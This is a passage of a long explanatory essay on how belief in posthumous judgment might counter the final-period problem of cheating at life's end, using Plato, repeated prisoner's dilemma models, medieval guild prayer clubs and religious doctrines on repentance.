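# Belief in Judgment After Death and the Problem of the Last Chance to Cheat

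## Why the last act is a problem, and how judgment after death answers it

Belief in judgment after death is the belief that a god or an impersonal law will assess a person's conduct after death and reward or punish that same person for it. This ancient belief bears on a practical problem that economists and game theorists have studied. People treat one another well partly because of what others may do in return, but at the very end of a person's life, others can do nothing more to them.

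Near the start of Plato's *Republic* (1930 translation), Cephalus, the elderly owner of an Athenian shield factory, gives an early account of how belief in judgment after death affects people. Socrates asks him what the greatest benefit of his wealth has been. Cephalus answers that when a man realises he is going to die, he starts to worry about stories he used to laugh at, in which wrongdoers are punished in the world below. The mere suspicion that "there may be some truth in them" is enough to make him look back over his life for people he has wronged. Cephalus thinks wealth helps because a man who has it need not cheat anybody, or die owing a sacrifice to a god or money to another man.

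In this account, the fear of judgment comes late in life, and Cephalus does not say that it kept him honest when he was young. It is also hard to tell how much of his honesty it explains. Rout (2025), in *The Role of Cephalus in Plato's Republic*, attributes his interest in living justly partly to the fear, but she also quotes his son, the orator Lysias, who told a court that Cephalus had lived in Athens for thirty years without bringing or facing a lawsuit. Lysias had reason to flatter his father, though Rout doubts that he was lying. A man with that record may have been honest without much fear of punishment. Plato's translator Paul Shorey notes that Plato sets this motive aside in his main argument and returns to it only in the tenth and last book.

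### The last round, in numbers

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume illustrated the problem with two farmers, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but the farmer who gets help today will have no reason to return it tomorrow. His neighbour expects this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests.

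The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of such cases. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect (cheat). Say each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Now suppose they play exactly three rounds, both know this, and each cares only about their own total.

Nothing follows round three, so neither player can reward or punish what the other does there. A player who defects earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so both defect. In round two, each player can work out that round three will bring 1 point whatever they do now. Cooperating in round two therefore brings no later benefit, and both defect again. The same reasoning leads both to defect in round one. The table shows what a player can expect to earn from the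 current round onward.

| Round | Points already certain from later rounds | If the other cooperates: cooperate / defect | If the other defects: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 / 6 | 1 / 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 / 7 | 2 / 3 |

Each player ends with 3 points, when steady cooperation would have given each 9. Game theorists call this reasoning, from the last move to the first, backward induction. The final period is the last occasion on which someone can act, with no reply possible afterwards. The final-period problem has two parts. People lose their reason to cooperate in a final period they can foresee, and this loss spreads to the rounds before it.

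The spread of cheating from the last round to earlier ones is the weaker part of the argument. Backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other is rational and selfish, even after a long run of cooperation that no such player should have produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even a small doubt can make it sensible to cooperate until close to the end, and that people in long games of known length behave much as they do in games of unknown length, except in the final few rounds. Earlier experiments had left it unclear whether players learn to cooperate less as they gain experience, as backward induction suggests. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) pooled those experiments and ran a new one. They found that the details of the game affect how much people cooperate at the start, though on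 a strict reading of the theory they should make no difference. But they also found that as people played the whole game repeatedly, cooperation broke down in earlier and earlier rounds. People die only once and can't learn from repetition in this way, so the problem for a human life is mostly cheating at the very end.

Mortality does not put ordinary people in a game of known length in practice. One argument holds that it does, because a shopkeeper cannot live for a thousand years or make more than one sale a second. He and a customer can therefore agree on a maximum number of dealings, and backward induction needs only a known maximum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly disputes this. For the argument to work, each of them would have to calculate the day on which future dealings stop being worth protecting, and believe that the other had done the same. Ordinary people with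 ordinary prospects don't do this, though someone with a terminal diagnosis is much closer to the position of a player in round three.

### Three ways to remove a final period

The simplest remedy is to leave the end uncertain. Suppose that after every round another follows with probability *p*, the continuation probability, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − *p*) points on average. Cheating now earns 5 points at once and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). With these payoffs, cooperation is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more. People do cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment in which people played against a computer, 9.5% cooperated in the first round when the continuation probability was 0.1, and 76% did when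 it was 0.7.

Even partial uncertainty about when the game ends can sustain cooperation. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) shows mathematically that partners can keep cooperating when each privately knows the latest date by which the game must end, even if those dates are closely correlated. Uncertainty protects cooperation for most of a life, but it fails when a person knows that this meeting is the last. The continuation probability for that person is then zero, whatever anyone else believes, and the final-period problem is at its worst.

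Another remedy is to give the person a stake in something that will outlive them. Cephalus, for example, tells Socrates that he will be content to leave his sons slightly more than he inherited, and a man who cares about his sons has reason not to leave them angry creditors or a bad name. This remedy requires no belief in an afterlife, but it does require the living to hold the dead man's conduct against his family, or at least against his memory. It can also encourage cheating, since a father who thinks only of his sons' inheritance has a motive to conceal a debt on his deathbed. Heirs' fortunes also depend on much else. After Cephalus died, as Rout recounts, the oligarchs known as the Thirty Tyrants seized the family's assets and executed his son Polemarchus without trial.

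Posthumous judgment, by contrast, places a consequence in the person's own future, after the last act. Suppose both players in the three-round game believe that they will lose 3 points after death for each defection. In round three, with a cooperative partner, defecting now brings 5 − 3 = 2 points and cooperating brings 3. With a partner who cheats, defecting brings 1 − 3 = −2 and cooperating brings 0. Cooperation is therefore better either way, as it is in rounds one and two. The players reach 9 points each, and neither incurs a penalty.

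If only one of them believes, and the believer's doctrine forbids even retaliation, the believer will cooperate three times and score nothing while the unbeliever collects 15 points. The belief protects only the people who deal with the believer, not the believer. That may be what matters for the last act of a life, because the people at risk are those who will be left with an unpaid debt or who rely on the dying person's word.

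People may also stay honest at the end of life because practicing honesty has made them prefer it, even if death remains the final period. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Dynamic Games*, model players for whom cooperating makes defection steadily less attractive, so that by the late rounds they no longer want to cheat. A devout woman who pays her debts in her last week may fear judgment, or she may have spent sixty years becoming someone who pays her debts, and her conduct alone doesn't show which.

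### What a believer has to accept

A threat of judgment gives people a reason to behave well only if they accept, or at least take seriously, five claims. First, someone or something sees the act, even if no human does. Second, the record lasts until the judgment. Third, the judge cares about this kind of act. A god who minds only about neglected sacrifices does not protect creditors. Fourth, the person who did the act will bear the result. A penalty that falls on some later being is a weak threat to anyone who does not regard that being as themselves. Fifth, nothing the person does in the meantime will let them escape.

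Plato gives a shorter list of this kind in the *Laws* (translated by R. G. Bury in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1926). The main speaker, an unnamed Athenian, says that anyone who willingly commits an impious act believes one of three things: that there are no gods, that the gods exist but take no interest in human beings, or that offerings and prayers can easily win them over. In terms of deterrence, he expects no judge, an indifferent judge, or a judge he can bribe. The Athenian then imagines such people admitting that most of them "do the wrong and then try to make it good."

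Plato's Athenian argues at length against people who believe the gods can be bribed. A god who took a share of stolen goods, he says, would be like a watchdog that lets wolves into the flock in return for scraps of the kill. His worry is sound, because a penalty that a wrongdoer expects to escape easily is hardly a penalty. He also claims that nobody who denies the gods in youth still does so in old age, but that some people believe to the end of their lives that the gods accept bribes. He offers no evidence for either claim beyond his own acquaintance with such people. If he were right, people would come to believe in the judge as they aged, but some would still think the judge could be bribed.

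In the *Laws*, Plato also concedes that some of those who deny the gods altogether are naturally just people who hate wrongdoing and keep away from those who practise it. On his account, then, a person can be honest to the end of life without expecting judgment after death.

### Punishment in this life and punishment after it

Research on religion and cooperation often uses the term supernatural punishment for two different beliefs. In one, a god or spirit punishes wrongdoing with illness, accident or a failed crop. In the other, the wrongdoer is punished after death. The Athenian combines them when he warns a young man that the gods will punish him whether he stays on earth or has gone to Hades. Modern statements of the theory are often just as broad. *Supernatural Punishment and the Evolution of Cooperation* proposes that fear of such punishment, whether or not the punishment was real,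 deterred cheats during human history, and that natural selection may have favoured this fear. Johnson and Krueger (2004) point out that police and courts are very recent compared with the millions of years over which human cooperation evolved, so something else must have kept cheats in check. That argument works equally well whether people feared a fever next month or torment after death. Either fear would also fit the "big gods" hypothesis, which holds that belief in powerful, all-seeing gods helps large societies to cooperate. *Beliefs about God, the afterlife and morality*, which draws on surveys from 87 countries, does treat God and the afterlife as two related sources of monitoring and punishment, although a believer may expect God to punish before or after death.

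Whether punishment comes before or after death may not matter much to a healthy person, but it matters a great deal to someone near death. In a hypothetical village, people believe that the spirits strike a thief with illness within ten years of the theft, with an equal chance in each year. A thirty-year-old thief faces nearly all of that risk, a thief with one year to live faces about a tenth of it, and a thief on his last day faces almost none. A blighted harvest the following summer can hurt the dying thief only through his family, so it threatens what outlives him but is no longer a punishment he would suffer himself. A penalty after death keeps its full force as death approaches, and it also becomes more immediate.

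Richardson and McBride (2009), in *Religion, longevity, and cooperation*, built a model around this contrast to explain the craft guilds of medieval England. A guild's members shared a reputation for good cloth, and each could profit by passing off bad cloth under it. In the model, if the only punishment for cheating is the collapse of that reputation, honest work survives only while the members' chance of dying in each period stays below a threshold. With the payoffs used above, the threshold is one half. This is the earlier condition on *p* restated in terms of the chance of dying, since a craftsman who dies plays no further rounds. Many guilds also prayed for their dead. Members believed that these prayers eased the pains of purgatory, where souls suffer for their sins before entering heaven, and the guild could strike a cheat off the list of those it would pray for. That threat becomes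 stronger as mortality rises, because members expect to need the prayers sooner.

The guilds also monitored their members themselves. Their officers, called searchers, inspected workshops and homes, and they kept parchment rolls of those who had died in good standing. The prayers needed surviving colleagues to say them, so in the model even this form of cooperation breaks down when mortality is so high that there may be no survivors. Richardson and McBride suggest this might explain why institutions failed in the first years of the Black Death.

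The history of guilds that combined trade with prayer fits the model fairly well. They spread rapidly after the plague of 1348 to 1350 and disappeared within a generation of 1547, when the English crown banned prayers for the dead. But the ban would have ended these guilds whether or not craftsmen still believed in purgatory. The model also assumes both that belief and perfect monitoring of what members contributed to the prayers. It shows how a sanction after death could hold people to their word when worldly sanctions had failed, though it cannot show how many craftsmen made better cloth because of it.

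The same caution applies to evidence about punishment in this life. If people who fear illness from an angry spirit cheat less, that is good evidence that an unseen watcher can influence conduct, and it supports the parts of the mechanism that the two beliefs share, namely that someone sees, remembers and cares. It is weak evidence on whether people are moved by a penalty that no living person has witnessed and that falls on a self that must first survive the body. Relying on it could lead us to overestimate or underestimate the effect of belief in judgment after death. Illness and bad harvests come to everyone eventually, so a community always has examples that seem to confirm the threat of punishment in this life. But it also always has wicked people who prosper, and they seem to count against that threat. In the *Laws*, the young man has seen wicked people rise to greatness and has concluded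 that the gods are not paying attention. Part of Plato's answer is that the wicked may be punished in Hades, which no villain's good fortune can disprove.

The clearest way to tell the two beliefs apart would be to follow believers as they approach death. Fear of illness sent as punishment should weaken in the last weeks, when little time is left to fall ill, while fear of judgment should hold steady or grow, as Cephalus said it did.

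## Models of when an expected judgment deters

Cephalus only suspected that the stories about Hades might be true, but a suspicion can be enough if the punishment is large. Take a man on the last day of his life who could still deny a debt so that his family keeps the money. Call the value of this lie to him *g*. Let *S* be the extra punishment he would suffer for it, *c* his confidence that a judgment will come, and *r* the chance he gives himself of a pardon. The punishment he expects is *c*(1 − *r*)*S*. If he weighs gains and losses by how likely they are, he refrains when

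*g* < *c*(1 − *r*)*S*.

Suppose a lie is worth 10 to a man, the punishment is 1,000, and he thinks there is only a 5% chance of any judgment. If he puts his chance of pardon at 50%, he expects to lose 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25 by lying, so he tells the truth. If he is 99% sure of a pardon, he expects to lose only 0.5, so he lies. With these figures, he lies if he thinks a pardon is more than 80% likely.

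The threat can therefore restrain a sceptic but fail to restrain a devout man. Someone who is certain of judgment but 99.5% sure of mercy expects to lose only 5, which is less than the lie is worth. *S* also counts only the extra punishment for the lie, so it is close to zero for a man who already expects the worst for earlier crimes, however terrible that punishment is.

### Delay, pardon and rival judges

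A young person's punishment may be fifty years away. If he discounts the future at 3% a year, an expected loss of 25 at that distance counts for only 5.7, so a gain of 10 outweighs it. The same belief begins to deter him about 31 years before his death. This fits Cephalus, who laughed at the stories when he was young, but discounting explains only why a constant belief would matter more to him in old age. He also seems to have found the stories more credible in old age, which would raise *c*.

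An expected judgment may deter less if God pardons those who repent. In *On the prudence of adopting a 'Sin now; repent later' policy* (2023), the philosopher T. J. Mawson examines a plan he takes from the cartoon character Bart Simpson, which is to sin whenever it is advantageous and repent on one's deathbed. His example is a householder, Doug, whose builder offers to cut the bill by more than a tenth if Doug pays part of it in cash, so that the builder can evade tax. Accepting would spare Doug's family years of hardship, and he has no fear of being caught. If God fully pardons everyone who repents before death, Doug risks punishment only if he dies before repenting.

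Mawson points out that this risk depends on age and health. A healthy twenty-year-old will probably have time to repent, while an eighty-year-old at risk of a heart attack may not. So *r* tends to be high in youth, when delay has already weakened the threat. On a day that someone knows is his last, *r* depends on what he can still do after the act. A man who lies in the morning and expects to die at night has the afternoon to repent, but a lie told with his last breath leaves him no time. Mawson also asks how someone who planned all along to exploit God's mercy could repent sincerely. If he can't, he overestimates *r*, but his choice still depends on that estimate rather than the true value.

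One reply to Bart's plan is that repentance reduces the punishment without cancelling it. Mawson considers a God who always leaves enough punishment in place to outweigh the gain from the sin. If a believer is certain of judgment and of this partial pardon, a remaining punishment of just over 10 deters a lie worth 10. To deter the man with 5% confidence, it would have to exceed 200. A judge who wants to deter doubters must therefore threaten far more than the wrongdoer stands to gain.

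A large but finite punishment describes ordinary believers better than an infinite one. If *S* is infinite, the expected loss is infinite for any *c* above zero and any *r* below one, so no finite gain could justify even the smallest lie. Yet many people who profess belief in eternal punishment still lie and cheat. They may feel certain of a pardon, treat a remote danger as no danger, or not think about it when tempted. Whatever the reason, a model with infinite *S* predicts their behaviour badly. Infinite punishment also can't deter further wrongs by someone who already expects to suffer for ever, because they can't add to the total.

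The calculation also assumes a single judge. Suppose the dying man is a witness who could lie to protect his brother, and he thinks two gods might judge him. One punishes lying, and he expects to lose 25 if he lies. The other punishes the betrayal of kin, and he expects to lose 20 if he tells the truth. The expected punishment for lying is only 5 greater, so he lies for a gain of 10. If both punishments were infinite, he would have to subtract infinity from infinity, which is undefined. Philosophers raise a similar objection to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness makes belief in God the prudent choice.

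Rival judges who condemn the same act strengthen the threat. A man who gives one god a 3% chance of existing and another 2%, both of whom punish unpaid debts, has the 5% confidence used above. The two chances don't add up this way if each god condemns the other's followers whatever they do, because one of them would then condemn him whether or not he denied the debt. Pyne (2013), in *An afterlife capital model of religious choice*, finds that a religion competing for followers does best with an exclusivist doctrine, whatever its rival teaches. If so, competition may make such doctrines common and push religions towards judging allegiance, which does little to deter people from denying their debts.

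### Which acts the judge must weigh

The inequality covers one act, but people usually have a history with those they could cheat at the end. Whether belief in judgment keeps people honest throughout that history depends on which acts the judge weighs. In the three-round prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, a penalty of 3 points after death for each act of cheating kept both players honest in every round. A judge might instead ignore the first two rounds and demand honesty in the third, whatever the other player has done.

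Both players cooperate in round three, since each would do worse by cheating. But each also knows in round two that the other will cooperate in round three regardless. Cheating in round two therefore loses a player nothing later, and it earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, or 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Round two is now effectively the final round, so both players cheat in it, and the same reasoning leads them to cheat in round one.

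| What the judge punishes | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total for each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Any cheating in the last round | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Cheating in the last round, unless it answers earlier cheating | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Cheating in every round | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

If the judge cares only about the last act, the players keep 2 of the 6 points they would otherwise lose. For example, an aunt might believe that God will judge her only on whether she divides her estate fairly. Her nephew is sure of his share however he treats her, so her fairness gives him no reason to be kind to her beforehand. She would have more influence over him if she could still cut him out of the will.

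Allowing her to do so is one remedy. If the judge excuses last-round cheating in retaliation for earlier cheating, a player who cheats in round two gains 5 but gets nothing in round three, because the victim retaliates and he must still cooperate or pay the penalty. His total for the two rounds is 5, against 6 for honesty. This works only if the judge would still penalize him for cheating in round three. If the judge excused both players after one of them cheated, cheating in round two would bring 5 + 1 = 6, the same as honesty.

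Such a rule is hard to apply outside a game with three well-defined moves. People disagree about who wronged whom first, and a dying man with a grievance may sincerely think he has permission to cheat. A judge who weighs every act needs no such exception, and with these payoffs a penalty of just over 2 points per act is enough. But if the judge forbids all retaliation, believers remain easy to exploit.

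### Prayers as a sanction: the guild model

Richardson and McBride derive exact conditions under which the medieval guilds in their model could keep members honest. In every period each craftsman has the same chance *m* of dying, and he collects that period's profit only if he survives it. He earns πC if everyone makes good cloth, πD if he alone makes poor cloth under the guild's good name, and πNE if everyone makes poor cloth. Of these profits, πD is the largest and πNE the smallest.

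The first version of the guild has only worldly sanctions. If anyone cheats, all the members make poor cloth from then on. An honest craftsman has a chance of 1 − *m* of collecting the first profit, (1 − *m*)² of collecting the second, and so on, so he expects ((1 − *m*)/*m*)πC in all. A cheat expects (1 − *m*)πD at once and ((1 − *m*)²/*m*)πNE afterwards. Honesty pays at least as well when

*m* ≤ *m*\* = (πC − πNE)/(πD − πNE).

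With πC = 10, πD = 40 and πNE = 8, the threshold *m*\* is 2/32, or 0.0625. When the chance of dying in a period exceeds this, the threat of a ruined reputation no longer deters members from cheating.

The second version is a club that only prays for its dead. Members pay a fee *f* in each period, and the survivors spend the money on prayers for any member who dies in good standing. Let *v* be the value of those prayers to a member. He can expect to pay the fee 1/*m* times before he dies, so joining is worthwhile if *v* is at least *v*\* = *f*/*m*. With a fee of 1 and *m* = 0.10, the prayers must be worth at least 10 to him. Higher mortality helps this club by lowering *v*\*, since members make fewer payments before they receive the benefit.

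In the third version the guild uses the prayers to police the trade. A member who makes bad cloth loses his place on the prayer roll, but his colleagues go on making good cloth and he goes on profiting from their reputation. He therefore gains πD − πC in every period he survives, and he also saves the fees. To keep him honest, the prayers must be worth at least

*v*\*\* = ((1 − *m*)/*m*)(πD − πC) + *f*/*m*.

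At *m* = 0.10 this is 9 × 30 + 10 = 280. The table gives the thresholds for other death rates.

| Chance of dying in each period | Do worldly sanctions keep members honest? | Value of prayers needed for a prayer club (*v*\*) | Value of prayers needed to police the trade (*v*\*\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Yes | 20 | 590 |
| 0.10 | No | 10 | 280 |
| 0.20 | No | 5 | 125 |
| 0.40 | No | 2.5 | 47.5 |

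A requirement of 280 is severe. At that death rate, an honest craftsman can expect only 90 in profits over the rest of his life, so he would have to value the prayers at more than three times that sum. Most of the requirement comes from the assumption that a known cheat keeps his high profits for life. If cheating also lost him the guild's good name, so that he earned 40 once and 8 per period afterwards, prayers worth about 20 would be enough. A guild that could both expel a cheat and take away its mark would therefore have needed much less faith from its members than the formula suggests.

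The guilds seem to have relied on punishing the individual. Richardson and McBride report that the hundreds of surviving guild ordinances contain no threat to lower the quality of everyone's work because one member cheated. First offenders usually got a public scolding or a small fine, and the worst penalty was expulsion. An expelled man could not easily spend his illicit profits on prayers elsewhere, because most prayer clubs charged large entrance fees and required a long probation. People who thought that prayers worked because of the piety of those praying also had reason to avoid a known cheat.

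#### The fit with English history

Richardson and McBride compare the model with guilds in English towns between 1275 and 1550. Before belief in purgatory reached England in the late thirteenth century, towns had trade guilds but no clubs that prayed for the dead. Between 1275 and 1350, trade guilds, prayer clubs and guilds that combined the two existed side by side, and many craftsmen belonged to none of them. After the Black Death, which killed more than half the residents of some towns, almost every urban craftsman belonged to a combined guild. The Reformation ended the combined guilds, though some dropped the prayers and survived as trade bodies.

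This sequence agrees with the model's firmest prediction, that purely worldly guilds fail when death rates are high. But the dates are only suggestive. The historical table grades each kind of guild as absent, present or universal, without counts. Belief in purgatory and the death rate also rose during the same decades, so the two causes can't be told apart in this history. Richardson and McBride accept that living through a plague could itself strengthen belief. In the fifteenth century the death rate gradually fell, yet the combined guilds remained. The model permits this, but it allows almost any mixture of organisations at low death rates, so the guilds' survival is weak evidence for it.

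The model also assumes that survivors keep their promise to pray. The dead cannot punish colleagues who keep the fees without praying, so the guild's remedy for one final-period problem creates another. Richardson and McBride say that an extended version of their model, which they do not print, makes the promise self-enforcing. They also stress that each member must be confident that the others believe in purgatory, since people who don't believe in it have little reason to keep praying for the dead. Probation and screening would have helped members gain that confidence.

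Someone must also be left alive to pray. In a guild of *n* members, the chance that a man dies and at least one colleague survives him is *m* − *m*ⁿ. Because the model treats each death as independent and most guilds had between ten and fifty members, the danger that nobody survives is tiny. Even if each of ten members had a 50% chance of dying, all ten would die only about once in a thousand cases. This danger could explain the failures during the Black Death only if deaths clustered, as plague deaths in one street or household probably did.

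The model is less informative about a man who knows he is dying. Only survivors collect profits, so a craftsman certain to die in this period gains nothing from bad cloth unless he cares about his heirs. The threat of losing prayers also works only if the guild's officers catch him, because his colleagues must know what he did before they stop praying. Only belief in a judge who sees more than the guild does could deter a secret wrong by someone who knows it is his last day.

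### Recognising other believers

The craftsmen knew one another, but people also deal with strangers they will never meet again. *Religious Organizations* (Levy and Razin, 2009) models this case. Strangers meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once, so every meeting is a final period for that pair. Afterwards each person has good or bad fortune. Members of a religion believe that cheating makes bad fortune more likely, some much more strongly than others. Everyone else thinks fortune doesn't depend on conduct. Members also take part in a ritual that other people can see.

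The model requires that a player lose more by cooperating with a cheat than he gains by cheating a cooperator, so this example uses new payoffs. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, he gets 4 and his victim gets nothing. Good fortune adds 5 points and bad fortune takes away 5, a difference of 10. Cheating a cooperative partner gains a believer 1 point, so he refrains if he thinks cheating raises the chance of bad fortune by more than 10 percentage points. If his partner cheats, he loses 2 points by cooperating, so he cooperates only if he thinks cheating raises that chance by more than 20 percentage points.

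This model uses the deterrence inequality again but changes what people believe about their partners. Those whose fear is between 10 and 20 points are honest with people they expect to be honest and cheat the rest. They use the visible ritual to tell the two apart, so they cooperate with fellow members and cheat outsiders, while people with stronger fears cooperate with everyone. Religious observance thus reduces the risk that a believer will be honest with someone who cheats them.

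Levy and Razin prove that the ritual must impose some burden whenever part of the population stays outside the religion, because unbelievers would otherwise join to benefit from the members' cooperation. In the published version of the model, *Religious Beliefs, Religious Participation, and Cooperation* (Levy and Razin, 2012), groups with more demanding rituals are smaller and more cohesive, and their members hold more extreme beliefs. Even a demanding ritual does not reliably identify people who will cooperate, since the religion may still attract some members who always cheat.

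Members receive more cooperation from one another, which Levy and Razin call the material payoff, and expect good fortune as a reward for their own cooperation, which is the spiritual payoff. A person who is about to die has no more use for other people's cooperation. People at his bedside may still trust his word because of his lifetime of observance, but only his expectation of punishment still gives him a reason to be honest.

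Levy and Razin also find that a run of shared good fortune, such as an economic boom, leads some members to give up the religion, because cheats prosper along with honest people. Like the doubts of Plato's young man, this evidence counts only against punishment in this life.

### Religious acts as an investment in the afterlife

Economists have also treated prayer, attendance and giving as a kind of saving whose return comes after death. Azzi and Ehrenberg (1975) presented the first formal model in *Household Allocation of Time and Church Attendance*. Mangeloja explains in *Application of Economic Concepts on Religious Behavior* that a household in this model tries to get the most satisfaction it can from consumption in each year of life and from "after-life consumption", which depends on all its religious activity up to death. People may also go to church because they enjoy it or because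 membership helps them in business.

The model predicts that religious activity rises with age. Money saved early earns interest, while an hour of prayer counts the same at thirty as at seventy. At 3% interest, 100 dollars saved at thirty becomes about 326 dollars at seventy, so a household that wants both wealth and salvation should work first and pray later. The incentive to wait is stronger if acts near the end of life count for more. But a household that waits needs to know roughly when death will come, because an early death could ruin its plan, as it could Bart Simpson's. Mangeloja notes that Azzi and Ehrenberg also tried versions with a random date of death and could derive no predictions from them.

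Tests of whether church attendance rises with age, as the model predicts, have had mixed results, partly because older people have other reasons to attend. *Church attendance, age, and belief in the afterlife*, which compares 1973 with 1980, concludes that people's self-rated religiosity predicts their attendance better than belief in an afterlife does. Comparisons of whole populations fit the model. Papyrakis and Selvaretnam argue that longer lives lead people to postpone religion, which would help to explain why many congregations are both shrinking and ageing. *Religion and Political Economy in an International Panel* (Barro and McCleary, 2002) finds lower attendance where life expectancy is higher, but this is weak support because countries with longer lives differ in many other ways.

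*The (After) Life-Cycle Theory of Religious Contributions* (Blomberg, DeLeire and Hess, 2006) offers a sharper test, using religious giving. It assumes that people value their past giving both while they live and after they die. The total they want to have given, relative to their other spending, is then proportional to α + Ω*P*, where α is the value of giving in this life, Ω is its value after death and *P* is the chance of dying before the next period. If giving has no value after death, Ω is zero and the chance of dying doesn't affect this ratio. With α = 0.02 and Ω = 0.35, raising *P* from 0.2% to 10% makes the ratio about 2.7 times as large. With Ω = 0.01, the same change raises it by only about 5%.

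Blomberg and colleagues estimated the model with American household spending data from the 1980s and 1990s. Within groups of people born at about the same time, religious giving rose from just under 3% of consumption at age thirty to over 10% by their mid-eighties. A simulation with a high value for the afterlife reproduced that rise fairly well, while one with a low value showed much too small an increase. They also found that benefits in this life largely determine how much a household gives on average over the years. Approaching death seems to affect the timing of giving more than its overall level.

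This is the best evidence in this group of studies that people act on a concern for what follows death, though the rise could have other causes. Older people may spend less on everything else, or depend more on their church for company. *A City of God* (Cavalcanti, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) gives some reason to think that such benefits are not enough by themselves to make people invest in a religious community. In its survey of greater Rio de Janeiro, people who put more time and money into a religious community received more help from it. Respondents with no religion also expected such investments to help a person find work, but they tended not to make them. In a simulation based on a model fitted to the survey, the community's support disappeared when shared belief in an afterlife was removed, but the study did not observe what real people do when they lose that belief.

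*A model of religion and death* (Pyne, 2010) offers an explanation for surveys in which moderately religious people fear death more than either atheists or the very religious. The deterrence inequality also suggests one. An atheist puts *c* at zero, and a devout person may be confident of having met the judge's demands. Someone who half believes and has half complied expects the most punishment, and may also have the strongest motive to change late in life.

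That change might mean paying old debts, but it might equally mean making a donation. Investment models count religious effort, such as an hour in church or a gift to the parish, neither of which repays a cheated business partner. If people believe that such gifts can win a pardon, they believe in the kind of judge Plato's Athenian warned about, one who accepts a share of the profits. The rise in giving before death would then be evidence that people take judgment seriously, but also a reason to expect less honesty from them earlier, since anyone who counts on buying a pardon in old age starts out with a high *r*.

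## What religious doctrines judge, and when the account closes

A woman who lies about a debt on the last day of her life may hope for a pardon, and her religion largely determines how reasonable that hope is. Five questions matter most: who observes what she does, whether the judge weighs her whole life or the state in which it ends, when the account closes, whether late repentance can still bring pardon, and whether anyone else can make up for her wrongs. The answers supply most of the terms in the deterrence inequality, above all *r*, her own estimate of her chance of pardon. Many believers don't know or don't accept the official answers, so doctrine is only a rough guide to what people fear.

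### Who keeps the record

Jeremy Taylor, a seventeenth-century English preacher, argues in a sermon on the Last Judgment (printed in *The Whole Works of the Right Rev. Jeremy Taylor*, 1822) that human law controls people only where others can see them, not at night or behind closed doors. Some offenders are too powerful to prosecute, and some judges take bribes. Taylor guesses that courts punish scarcely two of every two thousand sins that deserve it. The figure is rhetorical, but the argument explains why a judge of the dead needs a witness to everything, who in Judaism, Christianity and Islam is God.

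In ancient Egyptian belief, the dead person's own heart served as a witness at the judgment. Wealthy Egyptians were buried with a *Book of the Dead*, a scroll of spells for use in the afterlife. The Fitzwilliam Museum explains that in spell 125 the dead person addresses each of 42 divine assessors and denies having done wrong. The picture that often accompanies the spell shows the person's heart on a balance against the feather of Maat, the principle of divine order. Osiris, god of the underworld, presides. The Egyptian Museum in Cairo's *Book of the Dead for the Priest of Bastet, Djoser* describes a papyrus on which the ibis-headed god Thoth stands before Osiris with writing equipment.

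The heart is evidence of how its owner lived, so it might contradict his denials. In spell 30B he pleads with it, "do not stand up as a witness against me", in a translation quoted by Scripture Central, a Latter-day Saint research organisation. Scripture Central also notes that spell 30B mentions the weighing but the text of spell 125 does not. An Egyptian who trusted the plea could believe that the gods saw and hated every fraud and still expect to escape, because his heart would not testify against him. He needed no remorse, and he could arrange his escape before committing the fraud.

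According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Negative Confession*, anyone who could afford a personal scroll paid a scribe to make one, while the poor had a rudimentary text or none. If owners relied on spell 30B to protect them, the judgment deterred rich people least, and they may have had the most opportunities to cheat. But the scrolls don't show that owners thought of the spell this way. An honest man who was anxious about the judgment had as much reason to want it as a thief did, and a reader could also learn from the denials in spell 125 which acts the gods would ask about.

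### What counts, and until when

According to the Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, death ends the time in which a person can accept or reject God's grace, and judgment follows at once. The soul goes either to heaven, immediately or after purification in purgatory, or to everlasting damnation. The *Catechism* describes purgatory as entirely different from the punishment of the damned, because everyone who enters it is certain to reach heaven.

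In this doctrine, a person's state at death determines whether they go to heaven or hell, but their earlier conduct still affects what happens on the way to heaven. A man who sincerely repents of a lifetime of fraud an hour before he dies can therefore escape hell but still expect to suffer before reaching heaven. This is close to the partial pardon that Mawson considered.

The Qur'an sets the deadline slightly earlier. In verse 4:18, God refuses the repentance of wrongdoers who wait until death is upon them to say "Now I repent!" Verse 4:17 promises forgiveness to those who repent soon after sinning, but the early authorities quoted in the medieval commentator Ibn Kathir's *Tafsir* interpret "soon" generously, and one counts any time before death. Ibn Kathir also cites a saying of Muhammad that God accepts repentance as long as the soul has not reached the throat. The early authorities place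 the deadline at slightly different moments, one just before the dying person sees the angel of death and another just before the last breath leaves the throat.

Commentators also disagree about who the verse applies to. Muslim and Quran reproduces two commentaries, one applying it to unbelievers in their death agony and the other to people who do evil deeds in general. Someone who accepts the narrower reading may think the deadline is meant for others. A later commentary, in Quran.is' *Surah An-Nisa (The Women) (Ayah 18)*, cites a saying that God accepts a believer's sincere repentance a month, a day or a moment before death, but holds that repentance in the throes of death comes too late.

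The Qur'anic deadline for repentance falls at about the time when people can no longer doubt that they are dying. Repentance therefore counts only while the person might still recover and have to live by it.

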